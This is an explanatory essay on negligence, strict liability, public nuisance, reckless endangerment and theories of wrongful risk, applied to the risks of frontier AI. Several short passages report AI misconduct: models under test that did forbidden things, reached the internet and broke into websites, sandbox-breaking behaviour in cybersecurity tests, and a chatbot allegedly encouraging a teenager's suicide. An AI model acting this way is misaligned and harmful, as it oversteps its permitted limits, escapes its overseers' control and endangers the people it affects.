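# Ultrahazardous activity, public nuisance and reckless endangerment as legal models for AI risk

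## What can the law do about a danger before it causes harm?

Ultrahazardous activity, public nuisance and reckless endangerment are legal doctrines about people who put the public in danger. Under the first, a person who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the injuries that result, however carefully he worked. Public nuisance lets a government sue someone for interfering with a right that everybody shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Reckless endangerment is a crime that a prosecutor can charge even when nobody has been harmed. Judges and legislators shaped all three long before large AI models existed, and lawyers now argue about whether they fit frontier AI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of training and releasing them. The hardest part of the argument concerns extinction risk, the chance that an activity ends human life. Most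 of the debate is about US law.

### Tort and crime

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. The injured person, called the plaintiff, decides whether to bring the case and can settle it for money at any stage. To win, she has to show that her version of events is more likely true than not. The court then usually orders the defendant to pay damages, a sum meant to put her back where she would have been without the injury. If the defendant behaved outrageously, the court may add punitive damages to punish and deter such conduct. Less often, the court issues an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or to stop doing it.

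A crime is a wrong against the public, so a prosecutor brings the case in the name of the state, and the victim cannot drop it. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For serious crimes, this nearly always includes proving a guilty state of mind, meaning intention, knowledge or recklessness (consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk). The court can then impose a fine, probation or prison. American prosecutors can charge companies as well as people, but a court can only make a company pay or put it under supervision.

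The same act can be both a crime and a civil wrong. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but a civil jury, applying a lower standard of proof, found him liable for the same killings in 1997.

### What a negligence plaintiff has to prove

Most accident cases are negligence cases. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and it has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a driver reads a text message as he approaches a crossing, hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg.

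Suppose a driver looking at his phone hits a pedestrian at a crossing and breaks her leg. He owed her a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this duty extends to everyone whom a person's activity foreseeably puts at risk, and that it needs no contract. He breached it by looking at his phone, which a reasonably careful person would not have done in his situation. Causation has two parts. First, the pedestrian must show that she would have escaped injury if he had been watching the road, so her claim fails if she stepped out so suddenly that an attentive driver would have hit her too. Second, the injury must be of a foreseeable kind, as a broken leg at a crossing plainly is. She must also have suffered damage, which here includes the broken leg, the hospital bill and the lost wages. If the car had stopped a yard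 short and she had walked on unharmed, she would have no claim, however long he had been looking at his phone.

This rule already applies to AI developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to them, and the first suits dispute whether developers breached their duty of care. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has sued OpenAI. It alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch ahead of a competitor. OpenAI answers that it tested thoroughly and took reasonable steps. If no user had been harmed, nobody would have had a negligence claim over that testing, even if it was rushed.

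Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks courts treat few kinds of choices as possible breaches of the duty of care. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. By analogy, a court would examine a developer's precautions but not the decision to build a poorly understood system in the first place. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On that reasoning, releasing a model at all could be negligent. He concedes that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them, and it is unclear how often an AI plaintiff could succeed with one.

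Strict liability avoids this dispute because it does not require proof of breach. In Weil's examples, a person hit by flying rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour who loses a hand to a pet tiger both recover damages even if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve this treatment for a few classes of case, including abnormally dangerous activities ("ultrahazardous" in older judgments), which stay highly risky even when people carry them out with care. A claimant must still have been injured and must prove that the blast or the tiger caused the injury.

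### Acting after harm and acting before it

Damages come after harm. So does some criminal punishment: a driver who kills someone may face a manslaughter charge, which requires a death.

Other legal tools apply before harm occurs. A legislature can ban texting while driving, and the police can fine a driver who does it on an empty road. Regulators can require a licence or an inspection before an activity starts. A judge can issue an injunction against a threatened injury if the person asking for it shows that the threat is serious enough. Prosecutors can charge some forms of risk-taking, such as drunk driving, as crimes in themselves. For AI developers, van der Merwe and colleagues sort the possibilities into safety rules that apply in advance, penalties for breaking those rules (which a company can face even if it has injured no one), and damages once somebody has suffered harm.

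Tort law affects what a company does before an accident only through what the company expects to happen afterward. A company that foresees a large judgment has a reason to spend money on safety now. Economists call this deterrence, and it is the main argument for using tort law to govern AI. Deterrence depends on the threat of liability being believable.

Letting people sue over a danger before it causes harm would raise several problems. Damages measure a loss, so a court has nothing to measure if no loss has occurred. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant's act caused her injury, which she cannot do before she is injured. And everyone within range of a risky activity would have a claim, including the great majority whom it will never hurt.

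One advantage of waiting for harm is that a court can examine an actual accident and decide what care would have been adequate. A regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, in a field that may have changed before the rule takes effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this flexibility one of tort law's strengths for a fast-changing technology. But they also note that years or even decades can pass between a complaint and a final judgment, and that most viable claims end in settlement, which sets no precedent for other companies to learn from. They say they would probably choose regulation over tort for frontier AI if they had to pick one.

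### Why the question arises for AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of three of the leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

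All three companies kept building AI models. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The company rated it "Critical" under its own safety framework, up from "High" for the previous version, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Their successors can rediscover about nine in ten of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug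 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The companies assigned these grades themselves, and none of them is a probability of extinction. The 2023 statement gives no odds and doesn't single out any signatory's product, so it isn't a confession. It is legally relevant because it may show what the signatories knew about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing about misuse of AI, say a court is more likely to find a danger foreseeable when companies themselves acknowledge it.

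Developers sometimes delay their own models. Amodei announced at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve security and alignment. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that since July four companies have reported models under test doing things that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models got onto the internet and broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. Such incidents are a problem for tort lawyers because they involve plenty of danger but hardly any loss to sue over.

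### No plaintiff, no solvent defendant

In 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers that the state should concentrate on deterrence by holding companies responsible for catastrophes they cause, and rely less on enforcement before any harm. Weil objected that this could not work for the danger described in a statement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the year before. His objection has two parts, which apply at different scales.

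Tort law cannot provide a remedy for human extinction, because no one would be left to bring a claim or hear it. When a single victim dies, the estate or the family can sue, as Adam Raine's family did. Weil adds that a catastrophe well short of extinction might disrupt society so badly that the courts stop working, in which case survivors could not sue either.

The other part of the problem is money, which would run out in a much smaller disaster. If a disaster killed a million people, the courts would still work and many people could sue, but the damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance. Once the company is insolvent, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan, who opposes Weil on strict liability, agrees with him that the prospect of damages cannot make companies take enough care against harms of this size.

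Both difficulties weaken deterrence. A rational company gives little weight to a lawsuit that no one would be alive to bring, or to the part of a judgment that it could never pay. The law can therefore only address extinction risk by acting beforehand or by imposing liability for smaller harms that leave people alive to sue and the company able to pay.

The three doctrines differ considerably in how far they let the law act before harm occurs. Each state has its own tort law and criminal code, so the table gives the usual pattern. Lawyers often look for that pattern in two works from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. The *Restatement* is an influential but non-binding summary of US common law, and the *Model Penal Code* of 1962 is a model criminal statute on which many states drew. "Abatement" in the third row means a court-ordered end to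 a nuisance, or payment for ending it.

| Doctrine | Who brings the case | Must harm have happened? | Mental state | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (for comparison) | The injured person | Yes | None required; careless conduct is enough | Damages |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The injured person | Yes | None; taking care is no defence | Damages |
| Public nuisance | Usually a state or local government | There must be an unreasonable interference with a public right; for an injunction, a threatened one can be enough | Varies: intention, recklessness or negligence, and none if the activity is abnormally dangerous | Injunction or abatement |
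| Reckless endangerment | A prosecutor | No; danger of death or serious injury is enough | Recklessness | Fine, probation or prison |

Roughly speaking, the less harm a doctrine requires, the more fault it requires. Under strict liability, a neighbour whose window is broken by blasting doesn't have to prove what the blaster was thinking. A prosecutor charging reckless endangerment doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, but must prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt. Public nuisance and reckless endangerment are attractive for extinction risk because officials can use them before a catastrophe, and neither an injunction nor a prison sentence depends on the defendant's ability to pay. Strict liability alone applies only after harm occurs, and the defendant may be unable to pay the damages. Weil accepts this, so he wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes limited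 harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

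## Does exposing people to a risk wrong them if no harm follows?

Strict liability, public nuisance and reckless endangerment differ in how much harm they require. This raises the moral question of whether endangering people wrongs them even if no harm results.

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) tests answers to this question on a case of Russian roulette. While a woman is asleep, her housemate points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at her and pulls the trigger once. The gun does not fire, and the housemate never does it again. Suppose also that the sleeper never finds out, so she suffers no injury, fear or disruption to her life. Hardly anyone would call the housemate's conduct acceptable, but it is surprisingly hard to say what the housemate did to the sleeper.

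### Is the risk itself a harm?

On the usual test, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The sleeper was not harmed on this test, because she wakes up exactly as she would have if her housemate had stayed in the kitchen. Claire Finkelstein, a law professor, argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that the sleeper was still harmed. As Bowen reconstructs the argument, people want not to be at risk, and a person's life goes worse when someone frustrates what she wants, whether or not she knows about it. If Finkelstein is right, a person suffers a loss as soon as she is exposed to a risk, and a court would have something to compensate.

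Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, disagrees. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) summarises his view as holding that exposing someone to a risk may wrong her, but the risk cannot be a harm. Perry and other critics raise a dilemma for the argument from desire. If a person's actual desires count, risk does no harm to people who don't mind it or who enjoy it. If only fully informed desires count, the sleeper would have nothing to object to, because she would know that the chamber was empty. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can avoid this dilemma by asking what the sleeper would want if she knew the odds but not the outcome.

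His own objection is that people usually dislike risk only because they dislike the injury it might bring. He gives the example of a man who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. If it snows and he never goes, the snow has done him no good. Similarly, the sleeper wanted to avoid the risk because she didn't want to be shot, so the risk did her no harm if she wasn't shot.

Bowen also objects to the arithmetic of counting risk as harm. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another has a 25% chance of the same shock. If the shock is a harm of 100 and each risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the risks are harms of 50 and 25. If both people are shocked, their totals are 150 and 125, although they have suffered the same thing. Finkelstein replies that the harm of the risk stops counting separately once the shock happens, because it becomes part of the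 harm of the shock. But then the shock makes the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, which is odd for two identical shocks. Any view on which a bigger risk is a bigger harm has the same problem, whatever the exact numbers.

These objections seem to defeat the idea that risk is the kind of harm that damages require, but they don't make the housemate innocent. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk, in the sense of a statistical frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime if liability requires harm. Reckless endangerment doesn't require harm, so for that crime the argument depends on whether a legislature may punish people for wrongs that harm nobody.

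### Wronging people without harming them

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek (2012) argues that a risk can wrong people by taking away safe options. This can set back their interest in autonomy without affecting their bodies, property or peace of mind. He compares risk to a trap on a path. Even a walker who never steps there has lost the option of stepping there safely. A drunk driver likewise makes some of a pedestrian's movements unsafe, and so can wrong her even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

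The roulette case is awkward for this theory, because a sleeping woman isn't choosing anything. Sebok (2013), in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, imagines the same game played on someone eating dinner and asks what has happened to his autonomy once the gun has failed to fire, since he then has the same options as before. Simons (2018), reviewing Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, describes a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill her at any time, whatever she does, so it makes none of her options less safe than the others, yet the surgeon has plainly put her in danger.

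Extinction risk resembles the sponge more than the trap. A person can avoid a contaminated field but cannot go anywhere on Earth to escape an event that kills everyone. If imposing a risk wrongs people by shrinking their set of safe options, a danger that makes every option equally unsafe does not easily fit that description. Oberdiek may have found one reason to object to some risks, but it is hard to believe that it is the main reason to object to extinction risk.

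Placani argues that deliberately endangering someone without their consent can violate their dignity by denying their standing as a person who matters. Her argument covers only people who raise the risk because they want the harm, so it leaves out a housemate who hopes the gun won't fire and AI developers who hope their models are safe.

Bowen sketches a different answer, in which people may have a right that others not bring them close to serious harm, as well as a right against the harm itself. He borrows an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger of falling even if it never falls, while a ball at the bottom of a hole is safe. On this view, the sleeper has a complaint because she could easily have died, even though she is no worse off. Bowen also mentions the possibility of judging the act by the evidence available at the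 time. On that evidence, the act had a one-in-six chance of killing her and no benefit.

Both answers give the right result for Russian roulette, and they apply to extinction risk better than Oberdiek's does. But they require a judgement about how close the catastrophe is. Anyone can work out the odds in roulette by counting the revolver's chambers, whereas people dispute the odds for frontier AI. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can therefore accept Bowen's principle and deny that developers breach it.

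### Risks that run only one way

Everyone endangers other people a little, so a theory of wrongful risk has to identify which risks people must put up with. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) proposed a test of reciprocity. A victim should recover damages if her injury came from a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed on the defendant. Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who has flown carefully owes nothing for a collision. A family in a house under the flight path poses no comparable risk to the pilot, so if his plane falls on the house, he must pay even if he took every care.

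Fletcher uses the test to explain *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about a reservoir that burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir brought a new kind of danger to mining country. He thinks its owners would not have been held liable if it had stood among mills and dams, where every owner's water threatened the others. The test rests on a principle of equal security, under which everyone may have as much safety from others as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else.

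Two companies racing to build frontier AI may endanger each other equally, like the two pilots. A retired bus driver does not endanger either company to a similar degree. On Fletcher's principle, the companies therefore cannot use the race as a defence against her claim, although each might use it against a claim by the other. But the principle entitles her only to damages, and only after an injury. Fletcher says that a breach of equal security does not by itself justify an injunction or a criminal penalty, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others.

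Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's reasoning supports charging people for the risks they impose, even before anyone is injured. A man who keeps an ocelot, a wild cat, enjoys an unfair advantage from the day he brings it home, and that advantage ends when the animal mauls a child. On that logic, she writes, "persons should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms". Hurd means this as an objection, since tort law does not impose liability for risk alone. Someone worried about extinction could take it as a recommendation, because a tax can be collected beforehand, while no one would be left to sue afterward. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend a related proposal by the philosopher David McCarthy, who would ground liability in a basic norm against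 imposing risk on others.

Other critics doubt that reciprocity matters much in itself. Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, thinks two considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Avoidability counts against AI developers, since they can delay a model while the bus driver has no way to avoid the risk. Benefits are harder to assess, because developers say that everyone will share them. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, locates the wrong in handing over to a machine or an explosive a task that calls for human attention to other people. That would cover a driverless car even if it were safer than a human driver. But the article, too, reserves strict liability for injuries that have happened.

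### When may a risky act go ahead for a price?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) starts from strong individual rights and admits that risk is a problem for them. If an act that is certain to kill someone violates that person's rights, it is unclear how small the chance of death must be before the act no longer does. He considers three policies for acts that might violate someone's rights. A society can forbid the act and punish it even when nobody gets hurt, permit it if the person who does it compensates those who are hurt, or permit it if that person compensates everybody exposed to the risk, including those who are unharmed.

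Nozick argues that one reason to forbid some acts, rather than allow them with compensation, is the fear they cause. If people could break each other's arms for a fee, everyone would live in fear, even knowing they would be paid, and the fee would not compensate people who were afraid but never injured. Another reason is that a fee that just leaves the victim no worse off gives the attacker all the gains from a deal the victim might have refused or negotiated. Nozick also observes that no payment can compensate for some injuries. A rule that permits such injuries only with full compensation forbids them in practice.

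An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, so Nozick says that people who ban him from driving for their own safety must compensate him for the disadvantage. He limits this duty to common activities that matter to ordinary life, and he deliberately excludes playing Russian roulette on someone without their consent and using an unusual manufacturing process. Training frontier AI looks more like the manufacturing process than like driving, so on Nozick's principle a government that banned it would probably not owe AI companies compensation.

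Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, but a developer could in theory pay everyone in advance for the risk. Suppose an activity had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and the developer valued each life at $1 million, far below the more than $10 million that US agencies use. The developer would pay 8 billion × 0.01 × $1 million, or $80 trillion, which is well over half of the world's annual economic output. If the chance were one in 10,000, the total would be $800 billion, which a group of very large companies might conceivably raise.

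So for a small enough risk, the objection to paying people in advance goes beyond arithmetic. A price per life comes from choices in which people accept a little more danger for a little more money and expect their families and countries to survive them. Nobody has set a price for losing those as well. And a payment that people cannot refuse is still the forced exchange that troubled Nozick. His scheme then leaves only prohibiting the activity or getting permission from the people at risk.

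### Who has agreed?

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a surgeon cuts a willing patient. Nobody has asked the world's population to consent to the risks of frontier AI, and asking would do little to resolve whether imposing them is permissible, because requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto.

One substitute is tacit consent, which is inferred from what people do. A customer who accepts an AI company's terms may agree to certain risks of using the product, but she can't agree on behalf of her neighbours. People who have no way to leave also don't consent to a risk by staying. David Hume made this point against the theory that people consent to a government by living under it. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

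The other substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what a reasonable person would accept if asked. Oberdiek's test of permissible risk takes this approach. According to Simons, the test permits a risk if no one, weighing the benefits and burdens to themselves, could reasonably reject the principle that allows it.

One objection to requiring consent is that it would forbid driving, since motorists endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Fletcher can answer that ordinary drivers endanger one another about equally, but this does little to justify the risk to pedestrians who don't drive. Oberdiek considers a wider class of activities, arguing that Amish farmers may reject cars but impose other risks of similar size for similar benefits, so they couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allows all such risks. Simons worries that this argument implicitly adds up gains and losses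 across different people, which Oberdiek set out to avoid.

The example of driving shows that people don't have an absolute veto over risks others impose on them, but it does little to justify developing frontier AI. Traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and the survivors can lower speed limits, redesign junctions and make drivers carry insurance. A principle that permitted both driving and a real chance of extinction would have to disregard whether anyone is left to correct the mistake, and a reasonable person could well reject it for that reason.

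### Benefits, and the people who would never exist

A developer might still argue that the gamble is good for the people it endangers. Doctors reason this way about an unconscious patient who needs dangerous surgery. Suppose a person expects to live another *L* years, and that advanced AI would either kill her at once, with probability *p*, or add *g* years to her life. Counting only her own expected years, the gamble benefits her if (1 − *p*)(*L* + *g*) is greater than *L*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *g*/(*L* + *g*). If AI would add ten years, a person with 60 years left would break even at a risk of about 14%, and one with eight years left at about 56%.

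These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a benefit to each person can justify a very high risk if nothing else counts, and that the old and the young would want different gambles. The calculation leaves out what people care about beyond their own lifespan, such as their children. It also compares building AI now with never building it. If a delay of a few years would bring most of the same benefit at much less risk, the right comparison is with the delay. The surgeon analogy is then weaker, because a surgeon who can safely wait for a better scan should wait.

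The calculation also leaves out future generations. If humanity ends, they will never exist, and on the usual test of harm, people who never exist cannot be made worse off. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), accepts that on theories that base wrongs on what individuals could object to, causing extinction wrongs the people alive at the time but not those who would have been born later. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war also destroys the rest of human history.

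The two views are compatible, because the loss of the future may be enormously bad without wronging any particular person. Tort law would then provide no claim for that loss, since a tort claim belongs to the person who was wronged. A legislature writing a criminal statute, or a government suing over a right that the public shares, doesn't face that obstacle in the same form.

### How far courts treat risk as damage

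*Negligence Without Harm*, by Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry (2023), collects statements that tort law requires harm from courts and scholars, including Finkelstein herself. But judges have made exceptions in two areas.

The first is medical monitoring, the cost of regular tests for someone exposed to a dangerous substance. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), a municipal landfill had contaminated residents' well water. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to compensate them for an increased risk of disease that nobody could quantify, but it let them keep about $8 million for medical surveillance, a sensible response to that risk.

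Many courts won't go that far. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for future medical tests to a railway worker who had no symptoms after his employer exposed him to asbestos. He had sued under the federal statute on railway injuries, and the Court ruled against him partly because tens of millions of people might have similar claims. In *Caronia v. Philip Morris* (2013), New York's highest court rejected a separate claim for medical monitoring by healthy long-term smokers. Courts also disagree about whether buyers can sue over product defects that have not yet caused trouble. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, calls the courts "intractably divided" and argues that they should reject such claims because risk alone sets back no interest.

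Medical monitoring awards make sense when a test can catch a disease early enough to treat it, but no test of an individual plaintiff would warn her of extinction from AI. A court could perhaps order a developer to pay for outside monitoring of its models, but that would go well beyond paying a patient's hospital bills.

The second exception is loss of chance, which arises mostly in medical cases. In *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), an English boy injured his hip in a fall, and the hospital missed the injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him 25% of full damages, £11,500 out of £46,000. The House of Lords reversed the award because the fall had more likely than not already made the disability unavoidable.

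Michigan's supreme court reached the opposite result in *Falcon v. Memorial Hospital* (1990). A woman had died after giving birth, and the staff had omitted a precaution that would have given her a 37.5% chance of survival. The court allowed a claim for 37.5% of the damages for her death, though the state legislature restricted such claims a few years later. Sebok sees the slow spread of the doctrine among American states as a sign that the intuition behind Oberdiek's theory is deep-seated.

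The doctrine helps less with pure risk than it first appears to. The boy had lost the use of a healthy hip and the woman had died, so each court was deciding how much of an existing loss to charge to the hospital. When a living patient, Malcolm Gregg, sued over a delayed cancer diagnosis that had cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Gregg at least had cancer, and statistics on other patients to measure his lost chance, whereas someone who lives through the release of a dangerous AI model has no illness to point to and no earlier cases from which a court could work out a percentage.

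## What makes an activity abnormally dangerous in law?

Courts that award damages for medical monitoring or a lost chance have loosened the harm requirement, but plaintiffs usually still have to prove fault. When an activity is abnormally dangerous, plaintiffs must prove harm but not fault, so judges need some way to decide which activities are dangerous enough for strict liability to apply.

### From a reservoir to the Restatements

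The rule began with *Rylands v. Fletcher*. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired engineers and contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly, and the reservoir burst and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. The legal economist Shavell (2018) notes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that Rylands himself was not at fault, but the House of Lords held him liable in 1868.

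The Lords upheld an earlier judgment by Mr Justice Blackburn. He had written that anyone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". His other examples included cattle that eat a neighbour's corn and fumes from an alkali works that make the house next door unhealthy. In the passage reproduced by Open Casebook, he added that the owner might be excused if the victim or an act of God had caused the escape. In the Lords, Lord Cairns added that the owner must have put his land to a "non-natural" use, which English courts now take to mean a use that creates an unusually high risk.

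The American Law Institute turned the case into a general rule in the first Restatement in 1938. A later judgment on the legal database Justia quotes the rule's two conditions for calling an activity "ultrahazardous". The activity had to necessarily involve a risk of serious harm to other people, their land or their belongings that "cannot be eliminated by the exercise of the utmost care". It also could not be "a matter of common usage". Storing explosives always qualified, because no precaution can make it reasonably certain that they won't go off.

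Section 520 of the second Restatement, published in 1977, replaced these conditions with six factors for a judge to weigh. Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, illustrated the factors with an 1822 case about a man whose hot-air balloon accidentally landed in a New York vegetable garden. A crowd ran to rescue him and trampled the vegetables. The balloonist had to pay for them, although nobody at the time could land a balloon precisely.

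| Factor in section 520 | The balloonist |
|---|---|
| (a) A high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings | He could not control where he landed, so some damage was likely |
| (b) The likelihood that the harm will be great | He could have crashed into the crowd |
| (c) Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Careful flying could not produce a precise landing |
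| (d) The extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage | Few people flew balloons |
| (e) Inappropriateness of the activity to the place | He flew over a crowded city, with open country nearby |
| (f) The extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community | Ballooning for pleasure did not seem valuable enough to justify the risk |

A judge does not have to find all six factors, but one alone is usually not enough. *Just Strict Liability* concludes that the new test, drafted by William Prosser, reduced the reach of strict liability. The change from "utmost" to "reasonable" care widened the rule on paper, since more risks remain after reasonable care than after the utmost care. But Prosser added a comment that reasonable precautions make most ordinary activities entirely safe, and factor (f) let judges excuse a dangerous activity because it was useful.

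Section 20 of the third Restatement, published in 2010, went back to two conditions. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors. Common usage, previously one of six factors, became an absolute bar to strict liability, as it had been in 1938, however dangerous the activity. The new wording may matter less in practice than it seems to. *Just Strict Liability* quotes a leading drafter of another part of the third Restatement, who observed that very few activities had qualified under the six factors and expected the same of the new test. The Restatements do not bind courts, and many states still use the six factors.

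According to the Institute's commentary, an activity is common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving, or if it is pervasive, as with a single company's gas pipes or power lines. Shavell lists some of the activities that courts have found common, including running a dam, irrigating crops, spraying pesticides, displaying fireworks and transporting hazardous substances. Other courts have found some of these uncommon.

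Judges reason similarly about animals. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* includes *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), in which a ram knocked out an 82-year-old farmer and broke five of his ribs. A Washington appeal court refused to hold the ram's owner strictly liable. Rams are dangerous, but farmers have always kept them for breeding, so the danger is not abnormal.

### Blasting, petrol and a leaking rail car

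Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. It can cause harm despite every reasonable precaution, and the typical victim has done nothing except own property nearby, as Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* explains.

On 27 November 1962, contractors building a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. She and the owner of a car inside the wrecked garage sued the contractors. Neither tried to prove negligence at trial. The judge awarded about $4,400 for the garage and $329 for the car, but two appeal courts ruled against the owners because of an 1893 precedent. It made blasters strictly liable if debris landed on the plaintiff's property, but required proof of negligence if the shock wave alone caused the damage. The judges of 1893 had feared that a broader rule would hold back building.

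New York's highest court abandoned the distinction in *Spano v. Perini* (1969). Chief Judge Fuld wrote that the court only had to decide whether the blaster or the innocent neighbour should pay for the damage, since nobody was asking to stop the blasting. The court sent the case back for a ruling on whether the blast had caused the cracks, because the contractors' expert blamed them on poor maintenance.

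*Siegler v. Kuhlman* concerned the death of Carol House, a 17-year-old who was driving home in Olympia, Washington, in 1967. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol broke away from a truck on the road above, crashed through a fence and landed in her path. Her car ran into the spilled petrol, which exploded. At trial, the trucking company offered evidence that it had serviced the trailer regularly and that the springs had broken under a stress no inspection could have predicted. The jury found no negligence.

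The state's supreme court held the company liable anyway. Hale (1972), in *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, reasoned that petrol is far more dangerous as freight than as fuel in a car's tank, and that no amount of care protects the public from hidden defects in metal or from other people's negligence. He added that such fires usually destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Under a negligence rule, then, victims of some of the worst accidents would be among those least able to win damages. A concurring judge thought the company should not be liable if a careless driver had hit its truck. Under section 522 of the second Restatement, by contrast, defendants remain liable even if a third person's unexpected negligence or recklessness causes the harm.

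The rail car in *Indiana Harbor Belt* held acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid. It began leaking through an outlet with a broken lid in a freight yard near Chicago in January 1979. Up to 4,000 gallons escaped and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours, according to the trial judgment, the Northern District of Illinois' *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987). The company that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on decontamination and sued American Cyanamid, which had made the chemical and loaded the car. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, reasoning that a spill might be unlikely but would do great harm so close to people's homes, according to ELR's summary, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987).

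Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision on appeal, in an opinion that Sykes (2007) calls standard teaching material in torts courses. Posner began with factor (c), whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Acrylonitrile does not eat through valves, so he concluded that somebody had been careless: the yard, the railway that hauled the car, the firm that leased it out or Cyanamid. If careful maintenance prevents nearly all such leaks, the threat of a negligence suit is enough of a deterrent.

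In his view, strict liability is useful when people can't prevent accidents by taking care, only by moving, changing or reducing the activity. He saw no realistic way to do any of these with acrylonitrile, because railway lines meet in big cities and detours mean longer journeys, often on worse track. He also worried about how far the claim would reach, since acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd for hazard among the 125 dangerous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes.

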